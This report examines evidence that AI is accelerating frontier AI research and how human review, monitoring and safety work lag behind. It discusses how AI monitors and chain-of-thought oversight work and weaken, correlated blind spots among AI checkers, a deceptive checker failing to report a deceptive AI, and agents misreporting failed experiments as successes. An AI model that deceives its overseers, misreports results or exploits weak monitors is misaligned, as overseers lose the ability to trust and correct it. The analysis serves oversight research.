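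METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the conclusion to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

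The main public evidence that AI development has sped up is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, so researchers can still measure progress after models master the older tests. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

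| METR's analysis | Acceleration | Time for a step that used to take eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 4.2 months |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 5.3 to 2.9 months |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 7.3 to 2.8 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 5.7 months |

The confidence interval allows for chance variation in the scores under one method of analysis. The wider range covers the results METR gets when it changes the method, and its lower end would mean almost no change. A reader who had only the index could as reasonably believe in a 50% speed-up as in a doubling.

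METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide to real progress. A simpler possibility is that the other companies have sped up less.

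An index also has no natural unit, so fifteen points near the top may represent less progress than fifteen points lower down. If so, part of the apparent acceleration would come from how the index is scaled.

Task length provides a partial check, because an hour means the same thing on every test. In June, Anthropic wrote that the length of task AI models can reliably complete had been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That is 1.75 times as fast, close to METR's figure. But the estimate depends heavily on which models one picks. In Anthropic's own examples, Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Sonnet 3.7 managed 1.5 hours a year later, and Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The first gain is about four and a half doublings and the second is three, so these models alone would suggest a slowdown. The test is also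 running out of hard tasks, so METR could say only that Mythos Preview manages "at least" 16 hours.

The index and the task-length test share a more basic limit because both use problems with clear answers. These are the easiest problems for companies to train models on, and agents were already strong at this part of research. Progress in judgement or on long, vague projects could be slower without affecting either measure much.

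### One jump or a lasting change of pace

A 1.9-fold rise over one year could come from a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, or from a faster rate that lasts. Only a lasting faster rate would leave supervisors less time for every later step.

The scores METR had for unreleased models kept climbing in a way that a single leap, when Mythos arrived in spring 2026, cannot explain. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing that leap and an otherwise unchanged pace. With recent internal models in the data, the estimate rose from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

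A jump combined with faster progress still fits the data. On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart using only the largest model family at each time, first Opus and then Mythos. A jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the points quite well. An eight-month step would then take 4.9 months instead of 4.2, so most of the lasting pressure on supervisors would remain.

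The internal models add less evidence than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current rate of 29 points a year. dprkay reads this as a sign that each is a version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. If so, the two add little evidence about whether progress has jumped or continued on trend.

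### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

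This claim is much harder for the public to check than the 1.9 figure. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could say that material had been redacted. Anthropic said it removed most of the key evidence to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a reasonable concern given that the report is about the dangers of acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, notes that the removed passages include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed to AI.

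Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. This may be true, since METR reached its conclusion after seeing both. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Readers have to take the 80% as an informed guess by a group with no obvious reason to exaggerate. Naam considers the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace, and points out that OpenAI publishes much more about how its agents perform.

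Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's, though its public wording made them sound lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

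METR and Anthropic worked from the same company's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. It does show that METR's number didn't come from an outsider misreading the data. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

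### No clear speed-up at Google DeepMind

A month before METR's report, Google DeepMind said that its AI progress had not significantly sped up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

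The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results. Agents and developers together finished one complicated code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. If DeepMind's index is sound, a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving noticeably faster. This is the best available reason to distrust arguments about the pace of progress that rely only on the amount of AI-written code.

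The 88% figure counts a developer who corrects one line the same as one who redesigns the whole change. It rules out a lab that runs itself, but developers could still each be getting through several times as much work as before.

Soon afterwards, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

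His remark doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. With diminishing returns, a lab needs more and more research to keep improving at the same pace. If AI now does the extra research, it can be a major cause of the lab's gains even though the index rises no faster than before. He may also have been thinking of newer models than the October report covered. More frequent releases are weak evidence either way, since a company can split the same progress into more, smaller releases.

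### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

The most dramatic number comes from OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If that probability rises to one third, the loss falls to 1.10. In November 2026, OpenAI published the record of its base models' loss on its own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

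Loss has real advantages as a measure. It does not run out of hard questions, as benchmarks do, and no AI judge has to decide what counts as success. It is harder to turn into a speed of progress. Researchers usually describe it with a scaling law:

L = L₀ + k × E^(−α)

E is effective compute, L₀ is the loss that no model could get below, and k and α are constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable part of the loss, L − L₀, shrinks by the same percentage every year. The loss therefore falls by less each year, so one would have expected OpenAI's curve to flatten.

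Taken literally, the scaling law implies an absurd rate of growth in effective compute. Under the law, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the growth rate of effective compute times the avoidable loss that remains. Less avoidable loss remains now, so for the loss to fall seven times faster, the exponential growth rate of effective compute would have to be more than seven times higher. A company whose effective compute used to grow by a factor of 9 a year would now need it to grow by a factor of at least 9⁷, or nearly five million.

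Ordinary scaling alone can't explain the figure. OpenAI may have found methods or data that change the scaling law, so that its old constants no longer apply. That would be a major advance, though possibly a single one. The test text may also favour newer models, because OpenAI's agents write a growing part of its code and a model trained on such code will predict it better. The time since early 2026 is also short, and a company trains few large base models in a year. The figure is strong evidence that something changed in OpenAI's pretraining, but weak evidence of how much faster its products improved, since that also depends on later training. It doesn't show by itself that AI agents caused the change.

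### How all of these findings could be true

The companies may differ only in how much research they have automated. Under the equal-weights assumptions, a twofold labour uplift makes models improve 1.2 times as fast, while a tenfold uplift makes them improve 2.1 times as fast. DeepMind could be near the first case and Anthropic near the second.

An acceleration of 1.2 would also be very hard to detect. Dividing the present rate of Anthropic's index by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. On a similar scale, a pace 1.2 times as fast would add about three points a year, less than twice the difference between what appear to be two versions of one model on METR's chart. A lab that had sped up by this much could truthfully report that it had found no significant speed-up.

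DeepMind and METR also explain similar facts differently. DeepMind attributed one of its models beating the trend to compute and investment, while METR attributed most of a larger departure from the trend at Anthropic to AI. Both may be right, but the effects of AI and compute are hard to separate if, as Tadepalli argues, more productive researchers also get more chips.

Combining companies' figures can also show an acceleration that no single company experienced. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Progress in the industry's best models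 can also appear to accelerate when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. METR avoided this problem in its main estimate by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

Future releases should help to distinguish between these explanations. If DeepMind is just at an earlier stage of automating its research, its index should rise faster as agents take over more of the work, without an equally large rise in compute. If the difference comes mainly from how each company measures itself, Google's and Anthropic's models should improve at similar speeds on tests that neither company designed.

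## Why human review falls behind the volume of work

AI agents have greatly increased the amount of work that needs review, but people still read and think at the same speed. When a company's staff can't keep up, it has to hold work back, review it less carefully or have AI review it. So far, companies have mostly done the last two.

### Work arriving and work examined

Suppose a team proposes 10 code changes a day and colleagues spend half an hour reviewing each one, for a total of five hours a day. Agents then raise the team's output to 80 changes a day, an eightfold increase that matches the rise in lines of code at Anthropic. If the team still has only five hours a day for review, the backlog grows by 70 changes a day. After 20 working days it reaches 1,400 changes, which is 140 working days of review.

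The team could use only changes that someone has reviewed. It would then finish 10 changes a day, the same as before it had agents. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) explains this with the Theory of Constraints, the management theory that speeding up one step doesn't raise output if another step is the bottleneck.

Delays grow even before work exceeds capacity. In the simplest queueing model, in which changes arrive at random and some take longer to review than others,

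average time to get through review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If reviewers can handle 10 changes a day, a change takes on average a fifth of a day to get through review when five arrive daily, one day when nine arrive, and two days when 9.5 arrive. Reviewers are therefore under pressure to hurry well before changes arrive faster than they can review them.

A team that wants the extra output has to change how it reviews. Its options follow from a simple identity:

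hours of human review = number of changes × share examined × time per examined change

If the hours stay fixed and the number of changes rises eightfold, the other two terms multiplied together must fall to an eighth.

If the team reviewed every change, it could spend just under four minutes on each. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a study in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to work out what a change is for, a four-minute review will catch only obvious faults.

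Or it could review one change in eight as thoroughly as before. A serious flaw in a single change would have a seven in eight chance of being missed. A bad habit that affects 20 changes would have a 93% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

If AI does most of the checking, the team seems to avoid both losses, but it then has to trust the AI's checks and no longer knows the work first-hand.

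The shortfall may be smaller than eightfold. If much of the extra code is trivial and useful output has risen only 2.5-fold, people could still review 40% of the useful work as closely as before. But they would first have to do some review to decide which 40% deserved that attention.

A missed flaw can also have worse consequences in AI research than in ordinary software. A company can usually withdraw a faulty code change quickly, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw that gets into a trained model may require retraining and may never be detected. AISI notes that risks now emerge during development, so a careful review just before release can come too late.

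### Can anyone read it all?

Lermen estimates how wide the gap would be if a company ran 10,000 automated researchers at once:

1. Each agent produces about 1,000 tokens a second, so together they produce 10 million a second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they produce 864 billion tokens a day, or roughly 10^12.
3. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week reads 600,000 words a week, so 1,000 full-time readers get through 600 million.
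4. Averaged over seven days, that is about 86 million words a day, or roughly 10^8.

If each token counts as a word, the agents write 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people can read. Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity, and that this capacity doubles every seven months. On those assumptions, the ratio passes a million after four years.

Lermen's figure for speed comes from a chipmaker's report of how fast its hardware could run one particular model. Real agents spend time waiting for experiments, but he replies that a company would give the idle chips to other agents. The 10,000 agents are hypothetical, but OpenAI's figures allow a similar calculation for today. In mid-August, its agents ran for about 25 hours per researcher each working day, or 124 hours a week. At a tenth of Lermen's speed, they would produce about 45 million tokens a week per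 researcher. The researcher still couldn't read everything, because that is roughly 75 times what they could read by doing nothing else, though the gap is over 100 times smaller than Lermen's.

A supervisor may not need to read everything an agent writes, just as a professor doesn't read every page of her students' notes. Most of what an agent writes is drafts, dead ends and intermediate reasoning, and very little of it ends up in a model.

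Bodkin and colleagues show how much a small random sample can reveal. They propose "comprehension audits", in which auditors pick a piece of research and test whether the people responsible for it understand it. If a share f of all such pieces would fail, the number of audits needed to find at least one failure with probability P is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
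|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Because the formula doesn't include the total amount of work, a company that produces eight times as much needs no more audits than before to discover that a quarter of its work is poorly understood. This is a good answer to Lermen for common problems, but it doesn't help much with rare ones. If one piece in 1,000 is bad, the company needs about 4,600 audits for a 99% chance of finding a bad piece.

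Supervisors also have to read some of the work behind the conclusions, because the most important information can be buried in a write-up. In Epoch AI's test, for example, the reruns were buried in Fable 5's write-up.

Lermen expects companies to rely on automated summaries, which would have to shrink the text about 10,000-fold. At that ratio, a 100,000-word book becomes ten words. A filter that picks out the passages people should read would be more useful than a uniform summary. Lermen describes a Google DeepMind plan of this kind, in which monitors that are cheap to run pass uncertain cases to more capable ones.

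Whether people can keep up with a monitor's alarms depends mainly on how many are false. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about 10,000 alarms, nine of them real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 100 people working full-time. If the monitor wrongly flags only one action in 10,000, it will raise about 109 alarms, which one person could review in a long day. Better monitors could therefore improve oversight far more than extra reviewers.

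### A company that doubled its output

Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. It has not published how long changes wait for review or how many get a careful reading. The most detailed figures come from an ordinary software company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The firm's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

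| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39% | 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate how far review fell behind, because the total number of changes also tripled. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that drew a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each person's capacity for careful review seems to have been nearly fixed, and the extra changes went through without it.

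The average developer changed about 12,500 lines of code in April 2026. At ten words a line, someone could read them all in a little over eight hours, or one working day a month, so reading speed was not the limit. Understanding the code and deciding whether it should exist takes far longer. The number of comments is only a rough guide to attention, because a reviewer may read the code closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment.

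The firm's waiting times fell after their 2025 peak because fewer changes went through careful human review. At that peak, the slowest tenth of all changes took 66 hours or more from first commit to completion. For changes that a person had commented on, that threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written change, extra bug fixes were no more common than extra new features, which suggests that the developer was doing more work overall rather than repairing damage.

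This is evidence against the assumption that less human review quickly leads to disaster, but it only covers faults that somebody notices. Developers can't undo a change until they know it is bad, and these measures leave out incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Customers usually complain about a flaw in a customer-support product, but a subtle mistake in how a company tests or trains a model may draw no complaints.

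*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a 2025 study by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but review time rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. If those figures describe the same teams over the same period, bugs per change fell even though total bugs rose.

Human reviewers also comment less on each line of AI research code than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with visible signs of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Together, these figures suggest that people were writing about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much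 code. Some of the fall may reflect wordier code rather than less careful reviewers, and some of the changes without visible signs of AI use were probably AI-written too.

### Why people stop checking reliable systems

More reviewers would not fully solve the problem, because people check work less when it is usually right. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, 2010) reviewed decades of research on this and found complacency in experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for their attention. Lermen expects the effect to be stronger in AI research, which is hard to spot-check.

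Reviewers become less careful partly as a reasonable response to experience. If one change in 100 has a serious flaw and each review takes ten minutes, a reviewer who catches every flaw finds one about every 17 hours of work. If agents improve until only one change in 1,000 is flawed, she finds one every 167 hours, or about once a month. On most working days, she sees no evidence that checking matters.

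She may be right to relax about ordinary bugs. If the flaw rate falls tenfold while output rises eightfold, the total number of flaws falls by a fifth. But a better agent makes fewer careless mistakes, so the flaws that remain are more likely to be subtle, and she will encounter them when she no longer expects any.

People also learn to ignore monitors that raise many false alarms. Lermen adds that even after a correct warning that a model is misbehaving, people still have to work out why it happened and how to fix it.

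Accountability can reduce complacency. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A company could apply this by making a named person accountable for each result. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time, and a reviewer responsible for eight times as much work still has to choose what to leave unread.

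### Letting AI check AI

AI can do the reviews that people don't have time for. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. Anthropic studied past incidents on claude.ai and found that this kind of review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached users.

Those bugs had all got past Anthropic's engineers, so catching a third of them is a considerable gain. The test can't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it left out the bugs that people had caught, and Claude might miss many of those. Anthropic also didn't report how often the tool raises false alarms. The analysis dates from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better.

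Developers elsewhere are handing over review to AI more gradually. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments for them to check, and between 13% and 23% let it comment on its own. Interviews suggested that developers were turning to AI review because the volume of changes was growing, though the survey can't establish the cause.

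Could a company make up for an unreliable checker by adding more of them? That depends on whether they miss the same things. If two checkers each miss a share m of flaws, the share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% of flaws. If ρ is 0.5, they both miss 12%. If ρ is 1, the second checker adds nothing, and neither would a hundred more.

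Models built in similar ways are likely to miss many of the same errors. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers reward similar behaviour, so the model that reviews a piece of code may share a misconception with the model that wrote it. Review can also fail without a shared misconception. If a researcher asks for the wrong test and the agent runs it correctly, a reviewer with the same instructions finds nothing to object to.

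Human colleagues also share blind spots, but a person who knows the project may remember something neither model was told, such as why last year's team rejected the idea. Companies can estimate how much the checkers' blind spots overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both checkers miss.

Lermen objects that automated oversight needs a reliable and aligned overseer, which alignment researchers don't yet know how to build. This doesn't rule out all automated review, since a tool that finds a third of the bugs is worth having even if nobody fully trusts it. The objection is much stronger when a company relies on the checker to notice that another AI system is deliberately misleading people, because a checker that is also deceptive might not report it.

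The reasoning that AI agents write out as they plan their actions has made their work easier to check. A stated intention is much quicker to assess than thousands of lines of code. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI agent reviews both the actions and the written reasoning of another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued that this reasoning offered a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, though some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

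Models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes monitoring this reasoning as OpenAI's main bet for checking whether its alignment methods work, and says the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

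This reduces the capacity for checking work while the volume of work is rising. Where written reasoning is no longer good evidence, people and monitors have to infer more from actions and results, which takes longer. Pachocki hopes that new methods can recover some of what monitoring has lost. He also expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, but this will happen only if companies wait until they have that confidence.

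### Approving work without understanding it

Even a perfect check of outputs can leave the reviewer without an understanding of the system. Suppose an agent proposes a new filter for training data, the tests pass, and the model's scores rise by two points. A reviewer can confirm these results in a few minutes without knowing what the filter removes, why that should help, or whether the benefit is likely to carry over to a larger model. Someone who does know can foresee problems that nobody has written a test for.

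Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work could become too great for humans to oversee long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague of his, who said that people were still reading the code a model generation or so ago. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, has described the next stage of adoption as one in which "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". These individual remarks don't show how common the practice is.

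Anthropic's definition of research that Claude "leads" requires a person to supervise, correct and approve the results, but not to understand them. Bodkin and colleagues found no published measure from Anthropic or OpenAI of how well their staff understand what they approve.

Understanding may also be harder to acquire. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can erode the skills people need to supervise it. In more recent randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were not significantly faster on average. But most developers in the code-review survey used AI to help them understand changes. The effect probably depends on whether people ask AI to explain the work or to do it.

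Researchers also used to learn about each other's work by accident. An Anthropic employee said that asking a colleague for help with a script created "a little mutual awareness", which asking Claude does not. Fewer people now come to office hours at OpenAI, so fewer colleagues hear about a strange result and wonder what caused it.

Executives and heads of large laboratories routinely choose a good direction for work they know mainly through summaries. But they can usually question a subordinate who understands the details, and they hear from several people with different interests. Those safeguards are much weaker if the same model does the work, summarises it and answers questions about it.

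Mistakes in summaries also do more harm as the volume of work grows. Suppose the best ten of the researcher's hundred ranked ideas each have a 10% chance of working, and the other ninety each have a 1% chance. Her agents report every real success, but they also report 5% of failures as successes. If she tests only the best ten, she can expect one real success and 0.45 false ones, so about 31% of the reported successes are false. If she tests all hundred, she can expect 1.9 real successes and 4.9 false ones, so about 72% are false. The agents misreport failures at the same rate in both cases, but she has much less reason to believe any particular success when she tests all hundred.

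She could have another agent repeat the seven or so experiments that seemed to work. If the second agent's errors were unrelated to the first's, only about 11% of the experiments that seemed to work both times would be false successes. If it made the same errors, she would learn nothing but might still feel more confident.

People can direct research through summaries if they can test those summaries independently. If they can't, they can still set budgets and stop projects, but the AI agents in effect decide which results to trust. Comprehension audits, in which the people responsible explain their work aloud without help from AI, would be a way to check for this problem. No frontier company has tried them yet.

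## Whether safety work can keep up with faster model development

One could object that danger depends on what models can do, and that the speed of progress only changes when people face it. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as capable whether it is developed in 2027 or 2029.

The damage a model can do depends on its abilities and on what people have ready when it arrives, such as tests that detect those abilities, safeguards that block misuse, vaccines and patched software. If these protections would improve between 2027 and 2029, the same model is more dangerous if it arrives in 2027; otherwise, arriving early only brings the same danger two years sooner.

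### Safety work per step of capability

What matters, as with checking, is how much safety work people and AI complete for each step in capability:

safety work per step = safety work per month / steps per month

Safety work includes testing models, building safeguards and *alignment research*, which is research on making models act as people intend. If model development and safety work both become twice as fast, each step in development gets as much safety work as before.

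Faster model development lowers the ratio of safety work to capability progress only if AI speeds up safety research less than capability progress, or if some safeguards take a fixed amount of calendar time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gives a version of this argument as a reason to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a post by rahulxyz (2026), quotes him as wanting to pace capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

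Keeping safety work in proportion to model development may not be enough, because later steps may need more safety work than earlier ones. Pachocki writes that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and he worries that progress in alignment may not "sufficiently outstrip" progress in general intelligence. That would be a problem at any speed, but it leaves less room for safety work to fall behind as development speeds up.

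### What early arrival could bring

AISI's primer warns that automated research could lead to dual-use capabilities sooner. These capabilities have both helpful and harmful applications, and the primer's examples are those needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse.

Chan and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which AI makes years of progress in months. Society could then face AI-enabled pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and widespread disruption of work before it had adapted to any of them. They also warn that a company or country could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict. More safety research would do little to prevent such a conflict, because the danger comes from rivals having less time to respond to each other.

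In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use the term "adaptation lag" for the general problem of safety and governance measures falling behind quickly changing capabilities. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from research, industry, civil society and policy. Clymer and colleagues thought the lag was arguably already a problem in April 2025 and could become much worse if AI agents learned to improve themselves rapidly with little compute or human help. They were highly uncertain whether agents would learn to do this.

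Someone who steals an automated AI researcher can use it to build better models without recruiting skilled staff, whereas an ordinary stolen model has a fixed set of capabilities. The stolen system could therefore keep getting more dangerous for months after the theft.

In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson argues that a burst of progress would leave less time to deal with every other risk from AI, including job losses, authoritarian misuse and misalignment. He thinks it is most important to go slowly when the most extreme risks are emerging.

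### Safeguards that take calendar time

More labour shortens some parts of preparing a safeguard and not others. If the work takes w months without AI, AI speeds it up by a factor u, and d months go on waiting for something that nobody can hurry, then

time to prepare a safeguard = w/u + d

For example, take a safeguard with four months of work and two months of waiting, and suppose that AI speeds up the work exactly as much as it speeds up capability progress:

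| Pace of progress | Time between steps | Time to prepare the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 8 months | 6 months | Ready 2 months early |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 4 months | Ready just in time |
| Three times as fast | 2.7 months | 3.3 months | About 3 weeks late |
| Four times as fast | 2 months | 3 months | 1 month late |

Even unlimited labour would not remove the two months of waiting. People can avoid delays by starting a step before the previous one is complete, as long as they know what they are preparing for. For example, governments can build vaccine factories before they know which virus they will face. Safety researchers can't start testing a model early in the same way, because the model has to exist first.

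METR, an outside assessor, needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate the company's acceleration. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, November 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). At that rate, a company would release about six models during an eleven-week assessment.

The comparison exaggerates the problem. METR was studying the pace of research across many models, which takes longer than testing one, and six releases may contain little more progress than two. Capability gain is a fairer measure than the number of releases. If a given gain used to take eight months, eleven weeks covered just under a third of that time. At double the old pace, the same gain takes four months, and eleven weeks covers nearly two thirds.

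The public may wait longer to learn anything. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models that existed on 15 July and came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Sixteen weeks is a little under half a step at the old pace and more than nine tenths of a step at double that pace. A reader who wants to know whether the latest models are safe therefore learns mostly about earlier ones.

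AI can shorten part of this work. METR used free AI from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. AI does less to shorten interviews with about fifteen employees, or the wait for a company to decide what to redact.

Tests also need replacing more often when models master them sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One way to find out how hard a new task is for people is to have them attempt it. If a skilled person needs three weeks to do the task, measuring its difficulty this way takes three weeks, however quickly an AI agent wrote it.

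Developers learn some things about a model only after people start using it. Pachocki describes OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

When failures are rare but sudden, wide use can make up for having less time to find them. If one conversation in 100 million goes badly wrong, a company that handles a million conversations a day will see an example about every 100 days, while one that handles 100 million will see about one a day. More users don't help with harm that builds up slowly, such as someone relying more and more on bad advice over six months. If developers had six months to observe such effects before the next step in model development, doubling the pace would leave them three.

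Companies use new models for their own research before releasing them, when relatively few people can notice problems. Lermen argues that rapid self-improvement could leave very little time to study one system and apply the lessons to its more capable successor. Those lessons may also go out of date because, as Pachocki notes, models increasingly have to deal with other AI systems that are changing too.

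An AI agent may find a security flaw and write a fix within hours, but a hospital still has to test the fix on its own equipment and find a safe time to restart that equipment. Pachocki thinks there is now a "narrow window" for using the best available models to secure critical systems.

One rough measure of that window is the time an ability takes to spread from a closed model, which its developer can monitor and restrict, to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. An organisation that takes five months to secure its systems would have finished before open models caught up in 2025, but might not now.

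The gap in months between closed and open-weight models can shrink even if open-weight developers get no better at catching up. If open-weight models stay the same number of steps behind while closed models improve twice as fast, the gap halves. Defenders lose as much time as they would if open-weight developers had halved the gap by getting better at catching up.

Clymer and colleagues write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. Two years used to cover three steps in model development, each taking eight months, and would cover six if the pace doubled. They add that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. Laws can take as long or longer, and governments can't respond to capabilities they don't know about. When their paper appeared, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before public release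 and had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used internally.

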